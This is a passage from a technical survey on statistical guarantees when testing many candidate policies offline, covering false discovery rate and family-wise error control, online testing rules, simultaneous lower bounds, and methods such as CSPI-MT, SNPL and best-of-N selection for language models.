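Combining rounds does much less harm if most of them produce good policies. If every round has five excellent candidates and five right at the bound, BH accepts about 5.15 policies per round on average, 0.15 of them unsafe. Over many independent rounds, the combined false discovery rate approaches 0.15/5.15, or about 3%. The danger is a long run of rounds in which the learning system finds no good policies and a few lucky candidates make up most of the acceptances.

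*The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern in simulations with 3,000 independent tests. Running BH at 5% on each batch gave an overall false discovery rate far above 5% when batches were small and real effects were rare. With batches of 1,000 there were three rounds, so the overall rate could not exceed 15%.

One error rate, the expected number of false acceptances E(F) divided by the expected number of acceptances E(A), stays controlled when rounds are combined. If it is at most 5% in every round, it is also at most 5% for the totals, because expected values add. But no useful procedure can always control this ratio, and Zrnic and colleagues note that BH controls it only approximately, when the number of tests is large.

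Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2020), in *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses*, use a modified ratio that counts a batch with no acceptances as one acceptance in the denominator. They state that control of this ratio also carries over when rounds are combined, but this can fail when acceptances are rare. If two independent rounds each test, at the 5% level, one candidate exactly at the bound, the modified ratio is 5% for each round and almost 10% for both together.

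### Sharing one error budget across rounds

Online methods for controlling the false discovery rate apply a single δ to all tests, present and future. The simplest approach tests the i-th candidate at level βᵢ, where β₁, β₂, … add up to δ. This keeps the FWER at or below δ, but later candidates have almost no chance of passing.

Javanmard and Montanari proposed two rules that allow higher levels after earlier successes. Their rule LOND tests the i-th candidate at level

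βᵢ × (D + 1),

where D is the number of candidates accepted so far. If an unsafe candidate passes, it adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the false discovery proportion, because there are now at least D + 1 acceptances. It passes with probability at most βᵢ(D + 1). Its expected contribution is therefore at most βᵢ, and the sum of these contributions is at most δ.

Suppose δ is 0.05 and the shares are 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on. If the first two candidates pass, the third gets a level of 0.01875 instead of 0.00625. LORD, the other rule, returns to the start of the sequence after each acceptance, so the third candidate would get 0.025. LORD limits the false discovery rate at the times when it accepts a new candidate. Both rules work for independent p-values, and Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan proved that LOND also works under PRDS.

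A user who tests r candidates per round can keep BH and adjust its level. Zrnic and colleagues give round t a share γ_t of the budget, where the shares add up to 1, and run BH at level

δ × γ_t × (r + B)/r,

where B is the number of policies accepted in earlier rounds. Suppose the advertiser plans 20 rounds of ten candidates, gives each round an equal share and accepts four policies per round.

| Round | Accepted earlier | BH level for the round |
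|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.0065 |
| 10 | 36 | 0.0115 |
| 20 | 76 | 0.0215 |

If nothing passes, the level stays at 0.0025. The rule is therefore strict in exactly the situation where repeated BH at 5% fails.

To see why it works, suppose a round accepts A policies, F of them unsafe, after B earlier acceptances. The round adds at most F/(A + B), or F/A × A/(A + B), to the combined false discovery proportion. Since A is at most r, A/(A + B) is at most r/(r + B). BH keeps the average of F/A at or below the round's level, so the round's expected contribution is at most that level times r/(r + B), which is δγ_t. These contributions sum to at most δ over all rounds.

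Zrnic and colleagues prove this for p-values that are PRDS within each round and independent between rounds. The argument above requires only that BH control the false discovery rate in each round, given the earlier rounds. New test trajectories in each round make this possible, even though earlier results shaped the candidates. The argument also works if the user doesn't know how the candidates depend on each other and so replaces BH with BY or e-BH. It does not work for Diverse Exploration as published, which keeps its old test data.

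Zrnic and colleagues also propose BatchBH, which can set higher levels because it replaces r with the number of policies that BH would accept if one more p-value were zero, usually only one more than it actually accepts. But *Online error control for platform trials* (2022), a survey of methods for medical trials that add treatments over time, notes that BatchBH needs p-values that are independent both within and between rounds. The p-values of candidates tested on the same trajectories do not meet this condition.

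In a test on credit card transactions with a target false discovery rate of 10%, BatchBH detected between 24% and 30% of the frauds, depending on the batch size, while LORD detected 23%. With batches of ten, the measured false discovery rate was 12.6%, possibly because the p-values all came from comparisons with the same sample of legitimate transactions and so were not independent.

Tests may also overlap in time, as when several teams propose policies for the same website. Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan developed rules for tests that share data with a limited number of recent tests and are independent of older ones. They set the level for each new test by assuming the worst-case results for the tests that share data with it. This handles dependence between valid p-values, but it cannot correct the p-value of a candidate chosen partly using the test data.

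E-values allow any dependence here too. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) lists e-LOND, a version of LOND for e-values, among recent methods. It accepts a candidate if its e-value E is at least 1 divided by the LOND level. Any accepted candidate then satisfies 1/(D + 1) ≤ βᵢE, so an unsafe candidate adds at most βᵢE to the false discovery proportion. This bound holds in every data set, as in the proof for e-BH. Since E has an expected value of at most 1 for an unsafe candidate, the expected addition is at most βᵢ.

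Online rules in the LORD family keep the sum of all levels used so far at or below δ times the number of acceptances. Lu and colleagues' own method removes a test's level from this sum once the user learns that the tested policy was truly safe, because accepting it could not have been an error. Suppose an advertiser has accepted three policies at δ = 0.05 and used levels that add up to 0.12. The limit is 0.15, which leaves 0.03 for the next test. If two of the accepted policies turn out to be safe and each was tested at level 0.02, the advertiser has 0.07 left instead.

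This method suits policy testing because deployment produces direct evidence about each accepted policy. However, it assumes that the user learns for certain whether a policy is safe. Live returns provide only another estimate, which may stay inconclusive for a long time if the policy's performance is close to ρ−. A user who releases the budget after only a few good days could exceed the intended error rate.

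## Using the accepted set: one policy or many

BH limits the average share of accepted policies that are unsafe, but not the chance that a particular accepted policy is unsafe. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on what the user does with the accepted set.

In the earlier batch of 100 independent candidates, 50 are so good that they always pass and 50 are just below ρ−. At δ = 0.05, BH has an FDR of about 2.5%. It accepts about 1.3 unsafe policies on average, and at least one in about 73% of batches. If a company splits its traffic equally among all accepted policies, about 2.5% of its visitors get an unsafe policy, averaged over batches. If it deploys only one, the risk that this policy is unsafe can be anywhere from near zero to about 73%, depending on how the company picks.

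### Picking one policy from the set

FDR control limits the risk of choosing an unsafe policy if the company picks one accepted policy at random, though companies rarely choose this way. A random pick is unsafe with probability F/A, and the average of F/A is the FDR.

They are more likely to use a criterion that the reward leaves out, such as cost. If the unsafe candidates happen to be the cheapest to run, perhaps because they offer fewer discounts, the cheapest accepted policy is unsafe whenever any unsafe policy passes, which happens 73% of the time. The same problem affects any subset the user picks from the accepted set.

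Picking the policy with the highest estimated return can be just as bad, because the highest estimate tends to have a large positive error. Among 50 equally good candidates with independent estimates and the same standard error, the highest estimate is on average 2.25 standard errors too high. When the standard errors differ, the noisiest estimates are more likely to be the highest. In tests on logs, these usually belong to the candidates furthest from the behaviour policy, because their importance weights vary most.

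For example, suppose ρ− is 0.080 in the batch of 100. The safe policies all have a true return of 0.100 and a standard error of 0.003, while the unsafe ones have a standard error of 0.015. An unsafe policy needs an estimate of about 0.109 to pass, but the best of the 50 safe estimates is typically about 0.107. Nearly every unsafe policy that passes therefore has a higher estimate than all the safe ones.

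| How the user picks one accepted policy | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.5% |
| Highest 97.5% lower bound | about 2% |
| Highest estimate | about 72% |
| Lowest cost, if the unsafe policies are cheapest | 73% |

Ranking by lower bound works well here because it penalizes noisy estimates, but BH does not guarantee that it will work in other batches.

Controlling the FWER removes the problem. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that if the accepted set contains no unsafe policies with probability at least 1 − δ, then any choice from it is safe with at least that probability, even if the choice uses the test data. In the batch of 100, Holm's method accepts all 50 safe policies and then compares the other p-values with 0.05/50 = 0.001. The chance that any unsafe policy passes is 4.9%, so the chance of picking an unsafe policy is at most 4.9%, however the choice is made. Holm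 also accepts as many safe policies as BH here, because they are all easy to detect. BH has an advantage only when some safe policies have moderate p-values.

A user who has already run BH can instead pick one policy by any rule and test it again at level δ on new trajectories.

### Lower bounds to report after BH

A list of accepted policies is more useful with a lower bound on each one's return, but ordinary 95% bounds are too optimistic after selection. Suppose a candidate's true return is two standard errors above ρ−, and the p-value threshold for passing is 0.0005, which requires an estimate at least 3.29 standard errors above ρ−. The candidate passes only if its return is overestimated by at least 1.29 standard errors. Its 95% lower bound is wrong if the overestimate exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which happens in about half of the batches in which it passes.

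Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005), in *False Discovery Rate-Adjusted Multiple Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters*, give a correction. If BH accepts A of r candidates, the user reports each accepted policy's lower bound at confidence

1 − Aδ/r.

A bound is wrong if it exceeds the policy's true return. The false coverage proportion is the number of wrong bounds divided by the number reported, or zero if the user reports none. Its expected value is the false coverage rate (FCR), and the correction keeps the FCR at or below δ.

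The proof for independent tests follows the one for BH, with wrong bounds in place of false acceptances. If BH would accept k policies with candidate i's p-value set to zero, that candidate's bound is wrong with probability at most kδ/r, and a wrong bound adds 1/k to the proportion. Each candidate therefore contributes at most δ/r. A bound on a safe policy can also be too high, so the sum covers all r candidates, not only the r0 unsafe ones, and the total is at most δ.

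As in the lower-bound version of BH, every accepted policy's bound at this confidence is at least ρ−. Every falsely accepted policy therefore has a wrong bound, so the FDR is never larger than the FCR.

In the advertiser's batch of ten, BH accepted five policies, so the confidence is 1 − 5 × 0.05/10 = 97.5%. The table below shows the bounds for ρ− at 0.080 and standard errors of 0.005, with Bonferroni bounds at 99.5% in the last column for comparison.

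| Rank | Estimate | Ordinary 95% bound | 97.5% bound after BH | 99.5% Bonferroni bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0955 | 0.0872 | 0.0857 | 0.0826 |
| 2 | 0.0933 | 0.0850 | 0.0835 | 0.0804 |
| 3 | 0.0907 | 0.0825 | 0.0809 | 0.0778 |
| 4 | 0.0905 | 0.0823 | 0.0807 | 0.0776 |
| 5 | 0.0899 | 0.0817 | 0.0801 | 0.0770 |

Benjamini and Yekutieli also prove the result for one-sided bounds under positive regression dependence. For the bounds, this condition must hold for the safe candidates as well as the unsafe ones, so a negative correlation between two safe candidates can break the bounds' guarantee, though not BH's false discovery rate guarantee. If the dependence is unknown, the user can accept policies with the BY correction and replace δ in the confidence-level formula with BY's lower level.

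Like the FDR, the FCR is an average over the set. Suppose 100 independent candidates are equally good, have the same standard error and are far enough above ρ− that all of them pass. Then A equals r, so the bounds use 95% confidence and about five of the 100 bounds are wrong on average. The highest bound belongs to the candidate whose performance was overestimated most, and that bound is wrong in 99.4% of batches. The policy is safe, but the company will almost certainly earn less from it than the reported minimum.

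### Bounds that hold for every candidate at once

Simultaneous lower bounds are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ, so a user can look at all of them, choose any policy for any reason and still rely on its bound. The Bonferroni bounds in the table have this property however the policies' estimates depend on each other. Holm sometimes accepts more policies, but it supports only the claim that the extra policies' returns reach ρ−.

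Candidates tested on the same log often have strongly correlated estimates, and Bonferroni ignores this. A less conservative method estimates the correlations and uses them to set the width of the bounds:

1. Estimate the covariance matrix of the candidates' returns from the test trajectories.
2. Simulate many sets of normal errors with that covariance, and divide each error by its standard deviation.
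3. Record the largest error in each simulated set.
4. Take the value that a fraction δ of these largest errors exceed, and call it c.
5. Set each candidate's lower bound to its estimate minus c standard errors.

Every bound is correct unless the largest standardized error exceeds c, which happens with probability about δ. The table shows c at δ = 0.05 when every pair of candidates has the same correlation.

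| Candidates | Bonferroni | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.58 | 2.57 | 2.08 | 1.645 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 3.28 | 2.37 | 1.645 |

If the estimates in the advertiser's batch had correlations of 0.9, four policies would have lower bounds above ρ−, whereas BH accepts five and Holm accepts two. The guarantee covers all four policies at once, but unlike Holm's, it is approximate because it relies on normally distributed estimates and an accurate covariance matrix.

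### Testing in a fixed order

If the training set gives a good idea of which candidates are best, the user can avoid dividing δ. In fixed-sequence testing, the user ranks the candidates before opening the test set, tests each in turn at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. Farzaneh and Simeone prove that this controls the FWER. The procedure can accept an unsafe candidate only if it reaches the first unsafe candidate in the order and that candidate passes, which happens with probability at most δ under any dependence between the tests.

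This extends the single-candidate test of Thomas and colleagues without making that test any stricter. If their one candidate passes, the user can test the runner-up at the full 5% level on the same test set, then the next, and so on. But if the first candidate fails, testing must stop.

The results of fixed-sequence testing depend heavily on the order of the candidates. If the advertiser's training set ranked them so that their p-values were, in order, 0.004, 0.001, 0.018, 0.041 and 0.210, testing at 5% would accept the first four. If the candidate with p = 0.060 came first, it would accept none. Even a perfect ranking does not help much if all the candidates are similar. With ten equally good, independent candidates that each have an 80% chance of passing a 5% test, fixed-sequence testing accepts about 3.6 on average and Bonferroni accepts about 4.6. Fixed-sequence testing is best suited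 to a batch with a few clear favourites.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use it in offline reinforcement learning to choose training data. They score logged trajectories for safety and keep those above a threshold. They want at most 25% of the selected trajectories to exceed a cost budget, and they tolerate a 10% error rate. Using 200 labelled trajectories, they start with a threshold that keeps the top 15% of scores and loosen it step by step until a test fails. The procedure certified a selection on four of fifteen benchmark tasks and none on the other eleven.

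The certificate covers the training data, not the policy learned from it. As with a single 5% test, the error rate does not limit the share of issued certificates that are wrong. Haroon and Fleming warn that this share can exceed 10% when the procedure rarely issues a certificate.

### Several candidates for one deployment: CSPI-MT

A user who will deploy only one policy may still want to test several, because they often can't identify the best one from a small training set. CSPI-MT, the method of Cho, Kallus and colleagues, tests several policies that each treat everyone whose score reaches a cutoff. It uses 20% of the data to choose the cutoffs and the other 80% to test them.

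The method first picks the cutoff most likely to pass. It then tries cutoffs with higher estimated gains, starting with those most correlated with the first choice, because they widen the simultaneous bounds least. It adds a cutoff only if the predicted lower bounds of all the chosen cutoffs stay above zero. On the test data, it computes simultaneous bounds on each cutoff's improvement over the baseline, using 10,000 simulated sets of errors. It deploys the passing cutoff with the highest estimated gain on the full data set. If none passes, it keeps the baseline. Using the full data for this choice is safe because the simultaneous bounds cover every cutoff that passed.

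Kallus and colleagues compared CSPI-MT with the t-test method of Thomas and colleagues, adapted to test improvements, and with CSPI, a version of their method that tests only one cutoff. They used simulated data and the French job-counselling experiment, which had 33,797 participants, with age as the score. They ran 500 simulations at each of several error levels from 1% to 20%. At the strictest levels, both CSPI and CSPI-MT achieved at least four times the average improvement of the t-test method. In the simulation where no cutoff could beat the baseline, all these methods stayed below their nominal error rates.

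Most of the gain over the t-test method seems to come from better estimation rather than from testing several cutoffs, because CSPI also more than doubled the acceptance rate in two simulations. Testing several cutoffs helped most in a simulation where treatment had no effect on three quarters of people, harmed those with the lowest scores and helped those with the highest. The baseline treated everyone, so the only way to improve on it was to leave out the small group that treatment harmed. Any cutoff in a wide range would do this, but the noisy 20% sample gave little indication of which one would pass.

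### Several safety constraints: SNPL

A company may need a policy to satisfy several requirements at once. *SNPL* calls the outcome to improve the "goal" and the outcomes to protect "guardrails". In its main experiment, a technology company was deciding which users should get text messages. The goal was to keep more users active, and the guardrails required that retention not fall and that messaging costs rise by at most 50%.

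BH can handle policies with several constraints without a separate correction for the number of constraints. The user computes a p-value for each constraint and assigns the policy the largest one. If the policy violates a constraint, its largest p-value can be at or below t only if that constraint's p-value is too, which happens with probability at most t. A policy with p-values of 0.004 for retention and 0.03 for cost enters BH with 0.03.

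The greater difficulty in the experiment was the number of candidates. The company had 2,949 policies and only about 13,000 observations for choosing and testing them, after using most of its 1.2 million observations to create the policies. *SNPL* uses all 13,000 observations for both purposes, in these steps:

1. For each policy, compute a lower bound for every guardrail and take the worst one.
2. Add random noise to that bound and compare it with a noisy threshold near zero. Keep the policy if its bound is higher, and stop after keeping a set number of policies, ten in the experiments.
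3. Compute new simultaneous bounds for the policies kept, at a slightly stricter error level.
4. Among the policies whose bounds are all above zero, choose the one with the highest estimated goal outcome. If there are none, keep the baseline.

The noise makes it valid to use the same data twice. It ensures that changing any one observation can alter the probability of any selection by only a small factor, so the selection can't depend too closely on chance features of the data. A result from differential privacy limits how much the reuse can increase the error rate. To allow for this increase, the final bounds use an error level of about 8.1% instead of 10% with the experiment's settings.

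This drawback is small compared with the benefit of reducing 2,949 policies to ten. With two guardrails, a Bonferroni correction over all the policies would put each bound about 4.1 standard errors below its estimate, compared with about 2.6 for ten policies at the stricter error level.

At 12,000 observations, the version of *SNPL* with guarantees at any sample size returned a new policy in 99.3% of simulations, compared with at most 34% for data splitting and Bonferroni. Its average gain was 150% higher than the best alternative's. Neither *SNPL* nor Bonferroni made any errors in these simulations, where the allowed error rate was 10%. Data splitting with large-sample bounds reached an error rate of 44% in one setting with 500 or fewer observations.

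*SNPL*'s advantage over Bonferroni disappears when the signal is stronger. With large-sample bounds, Bonferroni achieved the higher average gain at 4,000 observations. In a synthetic experiment with 2,500 policies and a stronger signal, Bonferroni returned a new policy 54% of the time and *SNPL* 20%. *SNPL* is therefore most useful for a very large set of policies whose effects are small compared with the noise. For ten or a hundred candidates, ordinary simultaneous bounds are simpler and may find more improvements.

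### Choosing N in best-of-N sampling

Simultaneous bounds also matter when the candidates are settings of a single system. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N responses to a prompt and a separate scoring model picks the one with the highest score. Each value of N defines a policy. A larger N raises the average score but can make the chosen responses worse if the scoring model is flawed.

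*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses N from logs that contain one response and its true reward for each prompt. The importance weight is the probability that best-of-N produces the logged response divided by the probability that the original model does. Companies that access a model through an interface often can't see these probabilities, but for a given N their ratio depends only on the response's rank. If a fraction u of the model's responses would score lower, and ties are negligible, the weight is N × u^(N−1). For N = 8, a response that outscores 99% of the others has a weight of about 7.5, and a median response has a weight of about 0.06.

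Schweisthal and colleagues use the same logs to estimate the value of each N and to choose among them, so a separate 95% bound for each N would not account for the selection. They therefore compute simultaneous lower bounds on the improvement over N = 1 and choose the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive.

They tested this rule on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 3,973 logged prompts and N up to 256. In the hardest case, N = 1 was best, so any other choice reduced accuracy. Choosing the N with the highest estimated value was harmful in 77% of 100 repetitions with importance weighting, and in 73% with an estimator that also used a reward model. With simultaneous bounds, these rates fell to 1% and 14%.

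Schweisthal and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% to bounds that were wrong too often at large N. At N = 256, the nominal 95% intervals for that estimator contained the true value only about 85% of the time in this case. Few logged responses rank high enough to carry much weight, so the effective sample size across their experiments fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. Simultaneous bounds, which correct for the number of candidates, don't fix inaccurate normal approximations.

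The caution also reduced gains when the scoring model was good. In one such case, no selection rule did any harm, but using the bounds lowered the average gain in accuracy from 21.9 to 16.2 percentage points with importance weighting, and from 22.9 to 20.6 with the other estimator.

### Choosing between FDR and FWER

The case for controlling the FDR is strongest when a company deploys many policies with equal traffic, as Diverse Exploration does, and can withdraw a bad one. Insisting on no errors would mean rejecting many good policies. In the earlier batch, where 50 safe candidates each had an 80% chance of passing a single test, BH accepted about three times as many of them as Bonferroni.

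When traffic is split unequally, the share of visitors who meet an unsafe policy can be much higher than the FDR. For example, if the company in the batch with noisy unsafe candidates sends 90% of its visitors to the policy with the highest estimate, that policy is unsafe in about 72% of batches. On average, about 65% of visitors then meet an unsafe policy, even though the FDR is 2.5%. A company should control the FWER if it plans to send most of its traffic to one policy or deploy only one policy from the set. It should also control the FWER if one unsafe policy could do severe or irreversible harm, because good results from the other policies do not compensate for that harm.

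Failing to deploy a better policy can also do harm. A hospital that insists on near certainty before changing a treatment may keep using a worse one for years. This is a reason to collect more data or test fewer candidates, so that FWER control is less likely to miss a better policy, rather than to accept a set with errors that the hospital can't reverse.

The FDR also does not depend on how far unsafe policies fall below ρ−. A policy that earns 0.0799 when ρ− is 0.080 counts the same as one that earns 0.050. Very bad policies seldom pass, but the chance of passing depends on the shortfall in standard errors, not in returns. A candidate one standard error below ρ− has a return of 0.077, about 4% below ρ−, if the standard error is 0.003. If the standard error is 0.015, its return is 0.065, about 19% below ρ−, and it is just as likely to pass. The FWER has the same weakness.

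Users can limit the damage by adding simultaneous bounds to BH. In the advertiser's batch, the lowest Bonferroni bound among the five accepted policies is 0.0770, so with probability at least 95%, none of the five is more than about 4% below ρ−. The company could set such a floor in advance and deploy only the accepted policies whose simultaneous bounds reach it. BH's guarantee covers the full accepted set, so if the floor excludes some policies, the FDR among the rest is no longer guaranteed to be below 5%.

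The table below matches the procedures to common situations. "Fixed" means the user tests once on a preset amount of data, and "staged" means the user checks results as data arrive.

| Policies deployed | Cost of one unsafe policy | Dependence between tests | Data | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, with a clear favourite from training | any | any | fixed | Test the favourite alone at level δ |
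| One, with several close contenders | any | estimated from a large log | fixed | Simulated simultaneous bounds, then choose freely among the policies that pass |
| One, with several close contenders | any | unknown | fixed | Holm, or Bonferroni if each policy needs a lower bound |
| Several, with a reliable ranking from training | severe, or unequal traffic | any | fixed | Fixed-sequence testing |
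| Several, without a reliable ranking | severe, or unequal traffic | any | fixed | Holm |
| Many, with equal traffic | small and reversible | independent or positive | fixed | BH, with lower bounds at confidence 1 − Aδ/r |
| Many, with equal traffic | small and reversible | strongly negative or unknown | fixed | BY, or Holm for a small batch |
| Many, with equal traffic | small and reversible | any | staged | e-BH on the current e-values |
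| One, or several with unequal traffic | any | any | staged | Holm on p-values from each candidate's highest wealth so far |
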